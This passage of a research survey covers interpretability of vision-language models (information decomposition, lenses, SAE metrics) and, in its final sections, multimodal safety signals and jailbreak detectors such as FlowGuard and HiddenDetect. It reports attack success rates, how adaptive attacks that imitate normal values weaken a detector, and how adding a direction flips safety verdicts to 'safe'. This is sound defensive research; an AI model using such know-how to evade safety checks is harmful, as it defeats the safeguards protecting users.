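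The size of the estimates also suggests a fault in the method. The average total for LLaVA-1.5-7B was about 22 bits, which would require more than four million equally likely answers. Elsewhere the paper defines Y as the model's score for the correct answer, which can take any value, but 22 bits would then require a correlation within one ten-trillionth of 1. The redundancy rule in the paper's appendix should make either vision-unique or language-unique information zero, yet both are above zero for five of the six question types. Wu and colleagues warn against relying on the absolute values and describe their terms as proxies, but the shares are ratios of those same values.

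### Decomposing the inputs instead

In *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models*, Xiu, Luo and Nakayama (2026) avoid the problem of location by measuring information from the original inputs, so language-unique information comes from the text. They recorded the probabilities that 26 models gave to the options in multiple-choice questions, then repeated this with the image or the text replaced by noise. They estimated the four terms using the 2014 definition.

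Xiu and colleagues' results for LLaVA-1.5 look quite different. By the end of training, synergy was the largest term in the 7B version, but language-unique information was the largest in the 13B version. When they decoded answers from intermediate layers, language-unique information dropped and synergy jumped at the last layer, whereas Wu and colleagues had found a late surge in language-unique information. On the general benchmark MMBench, models with higher estimated synergy lost more accuracy without the image, with a rank correlation of 0.81.

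Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding Modality Interaction in Multimodal Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition*, obtained broadly similar patterns with 20 models and six benchmarks. Models differed widely on MMBench:

| Model | Synergy | Language-unique | Accuracy lost without the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 1.10 bits | 0.63 bits | 11.2 points |
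| Gemma-3-4B | 0.17 bits | 1.70 bits | 1.3 points |

The amounts also depend on the benchmark. On MMMU, which tests college-level knowledge, Qwen2.5-VL-7B had 0.35 bits of synergy and 0.72 bits of language-unique information. A result from the LLaVA family on one dataset is therefore weak evidence about VLMs in general.

Synergy between the inputs doesn't rule out translation. If the question is always "What colour is the traffic light?" and the model answers "red" or "green", all the information is vision-unique. If the model must instead choose between options A and B, and their order varies at random, neither the photograph nor the text alone reveals the correct letter. The same bit now counts as synergy, although the model only has to name the colour and find it in the list. Multiple-choice questions thus raise measured synergy, and Fang and colleagues found less than 0.03 bits of vision-unique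 information in each of the 20 vision-language models on each of the six image benchmarks. They also point out that PID measures statistical dependence and doesn't identify the mechanism behind it.

### Telling translation from combination

One possible test compares matching and mismatched pairs of images and questions. In *GeoPID*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2026) analysed the hidden state at the last prompt position in 22 models. They removed the main directions along which image and text states vary, then measured how much information about the correct answer remained. They defined synergy as the drop in this information when they paired the questions with the wrong images.

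The ratio of synergy to total information in the hidden state was 3.55 for questions that needed both visual and textual evidence, 3.56 for those that needed only the image, and 2.24 for those answerable from the text alone. Ratios above 1 mean that the terms don't divide up the total as they do in ordinary PID. The first two ratios are nearly equal, perhaps because a wrong image removes visual information as well as any information from combining the image with the question. The comparison shows that the correct image matters, but not whether the model combined it with the question.

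A model can do both, first copying the colour to the text positions and then combining it with the question there, so a better test would find the layers where each step happens. Using all four traffic-light combinations, researchers could train linear probes for the colour, the question and the answer at the text positions. If the probes can recover the colour but not the answer at a given layer, the model has translated the image but has probably not combined it with the question yet.

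They could then change only the part of the hidden state that encodes the colour. Before the model combines the colour with the question, switching red to green should reverse the answer to both "Must I stop?" and "May I go?" After that, switching the colour should have no effect, but switching the part that encodes the answer should reverse the answer. A long gap between the first layer with a readable colour and the layer where switching the colour stops having an effect would mean that the model translates first and combines later. The experiment would also have to stop later text positions from getting information directly from the lamp, which could restore the original colour.

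## What interpretability scores measure

Researchers often reduce the results of probes, lenses and sparse dictionaries to an interpretability score, a number meant to measure how well people or a judge model can understand a token, a feature or a layer. The table lists six kinds of score. Each can be poor for reasons other than the computation being hard to understand.

| Score | What it describes | Other reasons for a poor value |
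|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy | One property at one layer | The probe is too simple, or had too few examples |
| Share of tokens that a judge can match to a description | The tokens at one layer | Narrow vocabulary, unsuitable similarity measure, strict judge |
| Coherence of the inputs that activate a feature (monosemanticity) | A feature | The similarity measure misses what the inputs have in common |
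| How well a written explanation predicts activations | An explanation of a feature | A weak explaining or predicting model |
| Faithfulness under deletion or insertion | A ranking of inputs or features | Other parts of the model take over, or the altered input is unfamiliar |
| Share of variance left unexplained (lower is better) | A dictionary at one layer | Too little training, too few features, unsuitable data |

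### The same hidden states with three lenses

Krojer and colleagues tested every lens on the same visual tokens with the same judge, so the gap between 24% for LogitLens and 68% for LatentLens comes entirely from the choice of lens.

The lenses also give different results across layers. In the models built on OLMo-7B, less than 25% of visual tokens were interpretable with LogitLens in the lower layers, but 60% to 80% were at layers 24 and 30. LatentLens scores varied less, but in some of these models they dropped to about 53% at the final layer. A researcher ranking layers by interpretability would therefore put late layers near the top using LogitLens, but could put the final layer at the bottom using LatentLens.

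Krojer and colleagues trained only on predictions of caption words, so training did not require the next-word predictions that LogitLens finds at image positions to be meaningful. This may be why Tuned Lens, a refinement of LogitLens, did not help. Tuned Lens trains a small correction for each layer so that the layer's prediction resembles the model's final one. With OLMo-7B and CLIP's encoder, it raised the score in early layers but lowered it by 31 to 44 percentage points in layers 24 to 31, and the average fell from 34.3% to 25.2%.

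A layer can also score low because of another part of the model. Krojer and colleagues retrained one projector from scratch and measured LatentLens scores along the way. After 1,000 steps, 67% of visual tokens were interpretable in layers 0 and 1 but only 17% in deeper layers. After 6,000 steps, both figures were about 75%. The language model's weights were frozen, so the deeper layers' scores rose because their input had changed.

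Scores also depend on the model used as a judge. Krojer and colleagues gave GPT-5 single words because full sentences made its verdicts inconsistent. Yet when they checked 50 examples themselves, the words before the matched word improved the description in 64% of them. *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities* similarly reports that VLMs often gave poor descriptions when asked to name a feature's concept directly. Its pipeline instead has a VLM describe the images, then a larger language model write and compare the explanations.

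An interpretability score therefore depends on the method as well as the layer. The statement "layer 8 is 70% interpretable" leaves out the vocabulary, the similarity measure, the judge and the pass mark, and changing any of them could change the number. A score well above chance shows that there is at least one way to interpret the layer, but a low score doesn't rule out that a different method would work.

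### Explanations that are too broad or too narrow

Bills and colleagues proposed in 2023 to test written explanations by prediction. One language model writes an explanation from examples that activate a feature. Another uses the explanation to predict the activation c_i on each new input i. The score is the correlation between these predictions and the actual activations a_i, over n inputs:

score = Σ_i (a_i − ā)(c_i − c̄) / (n σ_a σ_c)

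*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) compares 18 such metrics. It uses a neuron that responds to pets to show what can go wrong, and the same arithmetic applies to an example with lights. A feature might activate on three of six photographs, two showing red traffic lights and one showing a red brake light. The other three show green or white lights.

| Explanation | Activating photographs that fit it | Fitting photographs that activate the feature | Overlap |
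|---|---|---|---|
| Red traffic light | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Red light (correct) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Light | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Overlap is the number of photographs that both fit the explanation and activate the feature, divided by the number that do either. Only overlap picks out the correct explanation. In a common procedure, people see only the inputs that activate a feature most and judge whether the explanation fits them. This procedure corresponds to the first column of numbers, so it cannot penalise "light" for being too broad. The judge in the LatentLens study has the same weakness, since it checks whether a word suits a patch but not how many other patches it would suit. The most frequent abstract matches in that study included "foreground" and "background", which suit almost any photograph.

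Oikarinen and colleagues turned this idea into two checks. One removes half of the correct concept labels at random, and the other adds wrong ones. A reliable metric should give a lower score in both cases. Only five of the 18 metrics passed: correlation, cosine similarity, overlap, F1 and the area under the precision–recall curve. Correlation failed when researchers calculated it on a mixture of top-activating and random inputs, as Bills and colleagues had. If a concept is rare, such a sample contains few of the wrong labels.

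### Coherence depends on who measures similarity

A feature that stands for one concept should respond to similar inputs. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) bases its MonoSemanticity score on this idea. The score averages the cosine similarity between pairs of images, computed with a separate image encoder, and gives more weight to pairs in which both images activate the feature strongly. In a study, 71 people compared pairs of image sets, and their choice of the more focused set matched the score 79.0% of the time. Agreement was 93.5% when the two sets' scores were far apart, but 55.7% when they differed by less than 0.1.

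The best original neuron in each CLIP layer scored 0.01, compared with 1.00 for the best feature of the widest SAE. The formula may account for part of this gap because it rescales each neuron's activations to between 0 and 1. If a neuron's usual value lies halfway between its extremes, the formula gives substantial weight to nearly every image, and the neuron's score approaches the similarity of random images, no matter how focused its strongest responses are.

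The score also depends on the encoder used to compute it. Filus and Pokuciński (2026) compared three encoders in *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*. CLIP always gave the highest scores, followed by BLIP2 and then DINOv3. The average similarity between any two images follows the same order (0.52, 0.33 and 0.07), so a high score with CLIP may reflect the encoder more than the feature. Yan and colleagues reduce this problem by comparing a feature's top samples with random samples, using the same encoder for both.

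Filus and Pokuciński score a feature without an outside encoder, by representing each image as the set of SAE features it activates and measuring how much these sets overlap for pairs of images that share the feature. One feature responded to a mixture of animals, textures, boats and food. The MonoSemanticity score ranked it above a feature for islands and musical instruments, while the overlap score ranked it below. But the overlap score depends on the SAE's other features, so it is a poor measure when the SAE is poor.

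### Unexplained variance

For a transcoder that imitates a feed-forward network, the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is

FVU = Σ_i (y_i − ŷ_i)² / Σ_i (y_i − ȳ)²

where y_i is the network's output and ŷ_i the transcoder's. A perfect transcoder scores 0, and one that always returns the average scores 1.

Yang and colleagues trained transcoders for Gemma-3-4B on text alone and on a mixture of text and images. Training on the mixture gave a lower fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) at every layer, with the largest gap in the middle of the network. They suggest that visual features make the representations more explainable, but they measured each transcoder on its own kind of data, so the gap could also mean that the mixed data are easier to reconstruct. Layer 3 also had far more dead features, which hardly ever activate, than layer 15, so a poor FVU in an early layer could reflect a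 training problem.

FVU can be low even when a transcoder makes large errors where image and text combine. In the models that Krojer and colleagues trained, visual tokens had longer vectors than text tokens, often by a factor of 10 to 100. If feed-forward outputs follow the same pattern, visual tokens account for most of the total variance. Suppose they account for 95% of it and text tokens for 5%, and the transcoder misses 2% of the visual variance and 60% of the text variance. The FVU is then 0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.049. The transcoder would score well but miss most of the variance at the text positions, where a model like Gemma 3 first combines the photograph with the question.

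Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee the right features either. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* with artificial data built from 3,200 known directions, about 20 of them active at a time. They gave each SAE the correct number of features. When some directions were much more common than others, four SAE designs each explained about 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, nearly all of them common ones. TopK, the design that Yang and colleagues use, recovered 43%.

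### Deletion and insertion

A deletion test removes the parts of the input that an explanation ranks highest and measures how far the output falls. An insertion test starts from an empty input and adds the same parts back. The traffic-light rule shows why both are useful. An explanation that names only the lamp gets a perfect deletion score, because removing the lamp reduces accuracy to chance. But inserting the lamp alone does not improve accuracy, which shows that the explanation left out the question.

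Deletion tests for features can also be unreliable. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, examined a test that deletes the features most relevant to a class and compares the damage to that class's probe with the damage to other classes' probes. When the test deleted 500 features, scores got worse as SAEs trained for longer, which would make an untrained SAE look better than a trained one. When it deleted 50, scores from repeated runs on the same SAE varied by 23% of the average.

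### Random models and random dictionaries

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether common scores can distinguish a trained network from an untrained one. They trained SAEs on Pythia text models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. As a control, they gave a trained model a new random vector each time a word appeared, so that no word had a consistent representation.

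A language model explained 100 features from each SAE. It then read passages with highlighted tokens and judged whether those tokens activated the feature. In the largest model, the results for trained and random weights overlapped, while the control was close to chance. Reconstruction scores were often similar too. The gap between trained and random weights was wider in small models, and earlier researchers had found that such scores distinguish trained from random one-layer transformers.

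One possible reason is that random layers preserve structure already in the input. If an input is a sum of a few features, x = Dz, then multiplying it by a random matrix W gives (WD)z, a sum of the same features in new directions. An SAE can still find a feature for the word "stop", and a judge can easily explain it. The explanation is correct, but it describes the text rather than anything the network learned. Heap and colleagues also consider that random networks may make their inputs sparser, and they do not determine the cause.

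Entropy did separate the trained models from the random ones. If p_t is the share of a feature's activation that falls on token t, the entropy −Σ p_t log p_t is low when the feature responds to one word and high when it responds to many. It rose with depth in the trained models but not in the random ones, whose features kept responding to only one or a few words. Some of the wide range of words that activate the Gemma features studied by Damianos and colleagues could therefore be a sign of learning, although they took that range as evidence against monosemanticity.

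In February 2026, Korznikov and colleagues tested the opposite arrangement, a trained model with a partly random SAE. They compared ordinary SAEs for Gemma-2-2B with versions whose encoder or feature directions stayed at or near their random starting values.

| Score | Trained SAE | Partly random SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Predicting activations from an explanation | 0.90 | 0.87 |
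| Predicting a property from single features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

These results are less damning than they look, because the best-performing baseline is not very random. Its directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values, so they could still turn by up to 37 degrees. That is enough to bring a direction to a cosine similarity of 0.6 with an initially unrelated feature, whereas two random directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. The encoder was also free to learn. Explained variance fell to 0.58 with fully fixed directions and was 0.60 with a fixed encoder, where only about 30% of features had explanations that scored above 0.7. The scores can therefore detect a badly trained SAE but barely distinguish a good one from a mediocre one.

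Chanin's audit, from May 2026, supports this view. Scores for written explanations varied little from run to run, so a difference as small as 0.016 between two single runs was reliable for an SAE on the same layer of Gemma-2-2B. But when Chanin ranked four similar SAEs with different metrics, the average correlation between the rankings was only 0.08, compared with 0.44 for four very different SAEs. The most reliable metric used probes on 113 datasets, while an older version used five.

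All three studies used text models or artificial data, and the problem could be worse for VLMs. An encoder processes visual tokens before they reach the language model, so a lens or an SAE might still find "red lamp" in the hidden states of a language model with random weights. The 12% that LatentLens found early in training is a baseline for the projector and doesn't show how much the trained language model contributes.

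### What a score for a fusion layer would need

A usable score should come with a full description of the method, including which positions and features it covers. For example, Liang and colleagues scored only the shared features of their modality-aware SAE, which make up 40% of its dictionary, but gave ordinary SAEs a zero for every feature active in just one modality. This could have favoured their design, so they repeated the comparison with equal numbers of features, and their SAE still scored higher.

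The score would also need a baseline in which the encoder and projector keep their trained weights and the language model has random ones. Several methods should also rank the layers in a similar order. Agreement is stronger evidence if the methods share no components, since two scores that both rely on CLIP's embeddings may agree because of CLIP.

The score must also reflect whether a feature depends on image and text jointly, which common definitions of a "multimodal" feature don't require. *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models* (2026) calls a neuron multimodal when its visual description matches its image patches and its textual description matches its text, each with a similarity above 0.8. *Sparse CLIP* (2026) counts features that activate for both image and text inputs. Even a model without fusion layers, such as CLIP, can have many such features.

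A better test would record a feature's value v at a text position for all four traffic-light combinations and calculate the interaction:

Δ = v(red, stop) − v(red, go) − v(green, stop) + v(green, go)

| Feature (invented values) | Red, "Must I stop?" | Red, "May I go?" | Green, "Must I stop?" | Green, "May I go?" | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red light | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Red light plus question about stopping | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
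| Answer is "yes" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The feature that adds the light and the question responds to both inputs, but only the "yes" feature combines them in the way the answer requires. Half the photographs that activate the "yes" feature show red lights and half show green ones, and its questions are equally mixed, so a coherence score would probably rate it below the plain "red light" feature. Ranking layers by coherence could therefore put the layers that do the most fusion at the bottom.

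Researchers should calculate Δ from the hidden state along the feature's direction, before the SAE applies its threshold, because the threshold can create an interaction that the model never computed. Layers with random weights are also nonlinear and will produce some interaction by chance, so Δ needs the same random-model baseline as the other scores. Researchers can then change the hidden state along that direction to test whether the model's answer depends on it.

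## Safety signals in combined representations

A harmless question can be dangerous to answer when it is paired with an image that is also harmless on its own. *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost* (Dehghan Tarzjani, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "Can I cross now?" asked with a photograph of a red traffic light. Answering "yes" could get someone hurt.

A filter that checks the image and the question separately cannot handle this case. It must block all such questions, block all photographs of red lights, or let the dangerous pair through. Adding a risk score for the image to a risk score for the question doesn't work in general either. Suppose the photograph shows the light for cars, and pedestrians can walk across while it is red:

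| Light for cars | Question | Is "yes" a safe answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Red | Can I walk across? | Yes |
| Red | Can I drive on? | No |
| Green | Can I walk across? | No |
| Green | Can I drive on? | Yes |

This is the same pattern as in the table for "Must I stop?" and "May I go?". No sum of separate scores can reproduce it, so a safety check has to combine the two inputs.

### Hazards that models see but miss

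Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues built SSU-Bench, a benchmark of input pairs that differ very little, with one input in each pair safe and the other unsafe. In 60 pairs, the request stays the same and the images differ only inside one small region, such as the lamps of a traffic light. In 57 pairs, the image stays the same and one word of the request changes, such as "behind" to "beyond" in "Can I stand behind the railing?" For the pairs with different images, the researchers also asked perception questions such as "Is the traffic light red?"

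| Model | Pairs with both images perceived correctly (of 60) | Pairs with both verdicts correct | Unsafe images judged safe | Hazard perceived in these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 51 | 28 | 24 | 19 |
| InternVL3-8B | 48 | 15 | 39 | 30 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 48 | 23 | 15 | 12 |

In 61 of the 78 misses, the model answered the perception question about the hazard correctly but still judged the combination safe. In pairs that the models judged correctly, activation patching showed that the safety verdict depends on the text-mediated route, in which information passes from the changed part of the image to the text after it, and then to the last position. To find where the signal weakened in the misses, the researchers measured how far the unsafe image shifted the hidden states at each position, along the direction of the shift in correctly judged pairs. When a model missed a hazard it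 had perceived, the hidden states for the changed region shifted as far as usual, but those for the text after the image shifted only 9% to 20% as far. When the researchers asked the perception question about the same images, the hidden states for the text shifted 75% to 85% as far as usual, so the route itself was working.

The researchers then strengthened the text's attention to the visual tokens that pushed it most towards "unsafe". This recovered 32 of 59 missed hazards, while none of four alternatives recovered more than 18. The result supports their account of where the failure occurs, although it comes from a small benchmark with yes-or-no verdicts.

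Written explanations show a similar gap. *Learning to Reason About Implicit Multimodal Harm* (Saha, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 1,630 images with captions printed on them, 659 of which were harmful only because of how the image and caption combined. With a plain prompt, six open models had F1 scores of 46% to 67%, where guessing gives 50%, and GPT-5.5 scored 81%. A judge model rated at least 87.5% of the open models' explanations as describing the image and caption adequately, but only 52% to 76% as identifying why the combination was harmful. Asking the open models to first describe each part raised their scores by 17.5 points on average.

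The problem also arises with several images. *Safe Alone, Unsafe Together* (2026) tests sets of images that are individually harmless but harmful in combination. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro detected 59%, 64% and 71% of the unsafe sets, respectively, while four commercial moderation services detected 10% to 30%.

A detector trained on labelled examples can score well without solving the problem. Saha and colleagues found that one detector scored 80.8% on its own dataset but 47.3% and 49.8% on two others, probably because it had learned patterns specific to its own dataset.

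### Four questions about a safety signal

Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Safety Evaluation Should Measure Controllability Beyond Classification*, argue that evaluators should also examine the internal signal behind a safety judgement. They propose a controllability profile with four axes:

- Representation-level detectability: can a probe recover from a hidden state whether the input is safe?
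- Cross-modal specificity: does the signal depend on the image and text together, or does one of them produce it alone?
- Intervention sensitivity: does editing the hidden state change the signal or the model's output?
- Benign-preserving selectivity: does the same edit leave harmless inputs unaffected?

The researchers keep the four results separate because disagreements between them are informative. Each result also applies only to the layer, probe and kind of edit that produced it.

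The researchers compared LlavaGuard-v1.2-7B, a VLM that specialises in judging whether images are safe, with Qwen3.5-9B, a general-purpose model. The main dataset has three classes: benign, explicitly toxic, and implicitly toxic, where the harm depends on the combination of image and text. For each input, they averaged the hidden states at layer 24, which they consider the point just before the output where image and text come together.

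To isolate the interaction, they also ran each model on the image alone and on the text alone. If h_o is the averaged hidden state for the original pair, h_v for the image and h_t for the text, the residual is

r = h_o − h_v − h_t + μ_ben

Here μ_ben is the average hidden state for benign pairs. The expression resembles the four-part difference for measuring interactions, but uses a constant in place of the run with neither input. This substitution is harmless because if the model were additive, so that h = a(text) + b(image) + c, then h_o − h_v − h_t would be the same vector for every example. Adding another constant would still leave nothing for a probe to learn from.

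Averaging over positions weakens this guarantee. If leaving out the image also removes its positions, h_t averages over text positions alone, while text positions are only part of the average in h_o. The subtraction then leaves some image-only and text-only information in r, even without any interaction.

### A strong signal that comes from the text

Park and colleagues trained one probe on the ordinary hidden state and another on the residual. They tested both on a random split of the data and on groups of examples kept out of training.

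| Model | Probe input | Accuracy, random split | Accuracy, held-out groups | Average score for "implicitly toxic" from text alone | Cross-modal specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LlavaGuard | Hidden state | 91.3% | 33.4% | 0.870 | 12.5% |
| LlavaGuard | Residual | 98.3% | 98.4% | 0.017 | 88.9% |
| Qwen3.5 | Hidden state | 87.7% | 88.2% | 0.824 | 3.7% |
| Qwen3.5 | Residual | 63.0% | 64.2% | 0.716 | 21.0% |

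For LlavaGuard, accuracy with the ordinary hidden state fell to about chance for three classes. The residual probe kept its accuracy, and its score for implicit toxicity dropped from 0.862 to 0.017 when the image was missing. LlavaGuard's hidden states therefore contain a signal that depends on the combination of image and text, but a probe on the ordinary average learns an easier pattern that doesn't carry over to new groups.

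Qwen3.5 shows the opposite result. A probe on its ordinary hidden state reached 88.2% accuracy on held-out groups, but the average score for implicit toxicity was slightly higher for the text alone (0.824) than for the full pair (0.812). The probe had mostly learned to recognise the text. Even in the residual, the text alone scored higher than the pair (0.716 against 0.691). Reporting only the ordinary probe's accuracy on held-out groups would rank Qwen3.5 far above LlavaGuard and hide the probe's reliance on text.

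The dataset may partly explain this. If implicitly toxic examples are worded systematically differently from benign ones, a probe can classify them without the image. Using pairs with the same text but different images, like those in SSU-Bench, would rule this out.

### Editing the signal

For the interventions, Park and colleagues trained an SAE with 16,384 features on the same averaged hidden states. They ranked the features by how strongly each responded to the combination of image and text, and trained a classifier to predict the three classes from the features. They then edited the features and observed how the classifier responded.

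In LlavaGuard, deleting the top 5% of the ranked features that the classifier used lowered its average probability of implicit toxicity from 87.3% to 0%. Copying 30% of these features from toxic examples into benign ones raised it from 9.4% to 83.7%. In Qwen3.5, deleting 5% lowered the probability from 88.7% to 12.3%, but deleting 20% or more brought it back up to 69.4%.

The researchers edited the classifier's inputs, so these results unsurprisingly show that the classifier depends on the features, but not that the VLM uses them.

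Selectivity is a harder test. The researchers set the k highest-ranked features to zero and checked the effect on both toxic and benign inputs:

| Features set to zero | LlavaGuard: "implicit" on toxic inputs | LlavaGuard: "benign" on benign inputs | Qwen3.5: "implicit" on toxic inputs | Qwen3.5: "benign" on benign inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 88.7% | 82.6% |
| 4 | 0% | 99.4% | 91.9% | 80.2% |
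| 8 | 0% | 100% | 97.1% | 12.3% |
| 16 | 0% | 0% | 86.8% | 0.1% |
| 32 | 100% | 0% | 70.5% | 5.6% |

A good edit gives a low value in the "implicit" column and a high value in the "benign" column. LlavaGuard achieves this only in a narrow range, from four to eight features. With 16 features, the classifier labelled every benign input explicitly toxic, and with 32 it labelled everything implicitly toxic. These jumps suggest that larger edits produce feature combinations far from anything in the classifier's training data. Qwen3.5 has no comparable range of good edits.

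The ranking was also a poor guide to which single feature to edit. In LlavaGuard, editing the feature that responded most strongly to the combination had no effect because the classifier didn't use it. Deleting the highest-ranked feature that the classifier did use removed the toxic signal but also ruined the results on benign inputs. Deleting the sixth-ranked feature removed the signal and left the results on benign inputs intact. In Qwen3.5, the edits that strongly suppressed the signal also caused nearly all benign inputs to lose their "benign" label.

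### A modest effect on what the model writes

To find out whether these features affect LlavaGuard's responses, Park and colleagues removed the selected directions from its hidden states at layer 24 while it generated text:

h_new = h − α Σ (h · d) d

Each d is the direction of one selected feature, and α is the strength of the edit. They tested 200 pairs of a safe image and safe text that together call for a refusal, and 200 pairs that are safe together. Two models judged the responses:

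| Strength α | Unsafe responses, judged by GPT-5.2 | Unsafe responses, judged by Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Failures on safe pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.5% | 91.0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 94.5% | 86.5% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 92.0% | 83.5% | 0% |

At full strength, the edit prevented 7 unsafe responses out of 200 according to one judge and 15 according to the other. It did not worsen results on safe pairs, but the model still gave an unsafe response in more than four cases out of five. Removing the same number of random directions would show how much of the improvement comes from the selected features.

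The researchers give three reasons why the effect is much smaller than in the classifier tests. Removing directions from the hidden state is a weaker edit than deleting SAE features outright. The model can also compensate for a change in one layer as it generates more words. Finally, a judge limited to two verdicts misses any change in a response that is too small to alter the verdict.

### Why readable and controllable come apart

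A probe can detect a signal accurately even when adding its direction to the hidden state doesn't affect the model's decision. Suppose later layers base their decision on u · h, where h is the hidden state, and the probe uses w · h. Adding λw to h changes u · h by λ(u · w), which is zero for every λ if u and w are perpendicular. The probe can still be accurate if u · h and w · h are correlated in the data.

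Experiments outside vision also show that accurate probes don't always identify effective ways to steer a model. In *Detection Without Correction* (2026), probes could detect a language model's hallucinations, but steering along the probes' directions corrected none of them. In *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation* (2026), steering a model away from vulnerable code worked much better with attention heads chosen for their causal effect than with those chosen for the highest probe accuracy.

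The effect of a direction can also depend on the input. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) found that later layers in four models were sensitive to only a small set of directions, and that this set changed with the context. Interventions mostly promoted outputs that the context already supported. Leaving out directions that predicted a concept but had no causal effect improved median steering by 29% and reduced accuracy in detecting the concept by only 3%.

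Depth also matters. *Lagged Coupling* (2026) reports that representations become readable before they have a causal effect, and that at some points, pushing a hidden state along the probe's direction did nothing at any strength tested. SSU-Bench shows a similar delay in Gemma-3-12B, where a probe could predict the safety verdict for image pairs from layer 20, but adding the "safe" direction reliably changed the verdict only from layer 26.

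However, Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues found that, from about that depth on, a single direction at the last position could be used both to read the models' safety verdicts and to control them. Adding it to the hidden state for an unsafe input changed the verdict to "safe". Removing it in five neighbouring layers left at most 28% of the difference between safe and unsafe verdicts, while removing random directions left 92% or more. A direction derived from image pairs also worked on text pairs, and on a separate benchmark it predicted the models' verdicts with an AUC of 0.98 to 0.99.

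This result casts some doubt on the idea that Qwen3.5 has no usable control point. Park and colleagues averaged over all positions at one layer, whereas the SSU-Bench study used patching to find the position and layer that carried the verdict, and calculated the direction from pairs that the model had judged correctly. A similar search might succeed in Qwen3.5, but the study didn't test that model, and controlling a yes-or-no verdict is easier than controlling a written response. Pushing free-form answers towards "unsafe" increased the share that warned of a risk from 42–53% to 60–82%.

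### FlowGuard compares three predictions

Instead of controlling the signal, a defence can detect dangerous inputs and stop the model from answering. *Securing Multimodal AI through Internal Information Decomposition* (Yeon, Ha and colleagues, ICML 2026) introduced such a defence, called FlowGuard. It doesn't read hidden states and needs only the probabilities that the model gives to possible first words of its answer.

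FlowGuard obtains these probabilities three times: from the text alone (P_t), from the image with a neutral prompt such as "Describe this image" (P_v), and from the original pair (P_m). It then calculates four numbers:

- U_v = KL(P_m ‖ P_t), which is large when adding the image changes the prediction a lot.
- U_t = KL(P_m ‖ P_v), which is large when the actual text changes it a lot.
- R = 1 − JSD(P_t ‖ P_v), which is large when the image-only and text-only predictions agree. JSD is a symmetric measure of difference between 0 and 1.
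- S = ½ [H(P_t) + H(P_v)] − H(P_m), where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty.

Yeon and colleagues call S "synergy", but it measures how much more certain the model is, on average, with both inputs than with one. Suppose the question is "What colour is the traffic light?" From the text alone, the model gives "red" and "green" a probability of one half each, so the entropy is 1 bit. Given the image and the neutral prompt, its answer always begins with "The", so the entropy is 0. Given both the image and the question, it answers "red" with certainty, and S = ½ (1 + 0) − 0 = 0.5 bits. Partial information decomposition would find no synergy here, because with a fixed question all the information comes from the image. S would also be 0.5 if the model were certain of the wrong colour. In other cases, S can be negative.

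The detector learns only from harmless examples. The researchers calculated the four numbers for 10,000 ordinary questions about photographs and fitted an isolation forest to the results, which splits data at random and treats points that separate quickly from the rest as unusual. If a new input looks unusual, the system doesn't answer.

In tests on LLaVA-1.5-7B, FlowGuard lowered the success rate of the strongest attacks from over 90% to about 9%, and no attack succeeded more than 14.2% of the time. Text-only attacks still succeeded most often, and the safety classifier Llama Guard 4 often did better against them. For harmful requests that involved no special attack, FlowGuard reduced unsafe responses from 36.8% to 3.1% on a benchmark that includes harm arising from the combination of image and text. With GPT-4.1-mini, which reveals only its most probable next words, attacks still succeeded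 10.4% of the time on average.

FlowGuard detects unusual predictions, so it can block unusual but harmless inputs. The false-positive rate was 2.4%. On harmless questions with sensitive wording, accuracy fell from 82.1% to 79.5%, a smaller loss than with any other defence in the comparison. Attackers who know how the detector works could evade it more easily. When the researchers made attacks imitate normal values, the detector's AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.78 at a setting where 42% of the attacks still worked on the unprotected model. Stronger imitation made most of the attacks themselves fail.

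The same kind of detector did much worse on the model's raw final-layer hidden states, where 24% to 54% of attacks and harmful requests still succeeded. The hidden states may still contain the relevant information, but an outlier detector without labels has to find a few relevant directions among thousands, and ordinary differences between photographs can easily hide them.

### HiddenDetect looks for signs of refusal

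Jiang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *HiddenDetect*, avoid that problem by choosing a direction in advance. They listed words that often appear when a model refuses a request, such as "sorry" and "illegal", and built a refusal vector r with a 1 for each of these words and a 0 for the rest of the vocabulary. At each layer l, they converted the hidden state at the last position into scores for all words, as LogitLens does, and compared these scores h_l with the refusal vector:

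F_l = cos(h_l, r)

The method then uses a few safe and unsafe examples to find the layers that best distinguish the two. The safety score is the sum of F_l over these layers, and the method flags inputs with a high score. It requires no training. The average AUROC was 0.92 for LLaVA-1.6-7B, 0.90 for CogVLM and 0.83 for Qwen-VL.

For one set of image attacks on LLaVA, the AUROC was 0.83 with the selected layers, 0.64 with all layers and 0.50 without the selected ones. The signal was strongest in the middle of the network and weaker near the end, so a detector that read only the final layer could miss much of it. Attacks that involved images also delayed and weakened the signal. Later peaks correlated with higher attack success, but the delay may not be the cause.

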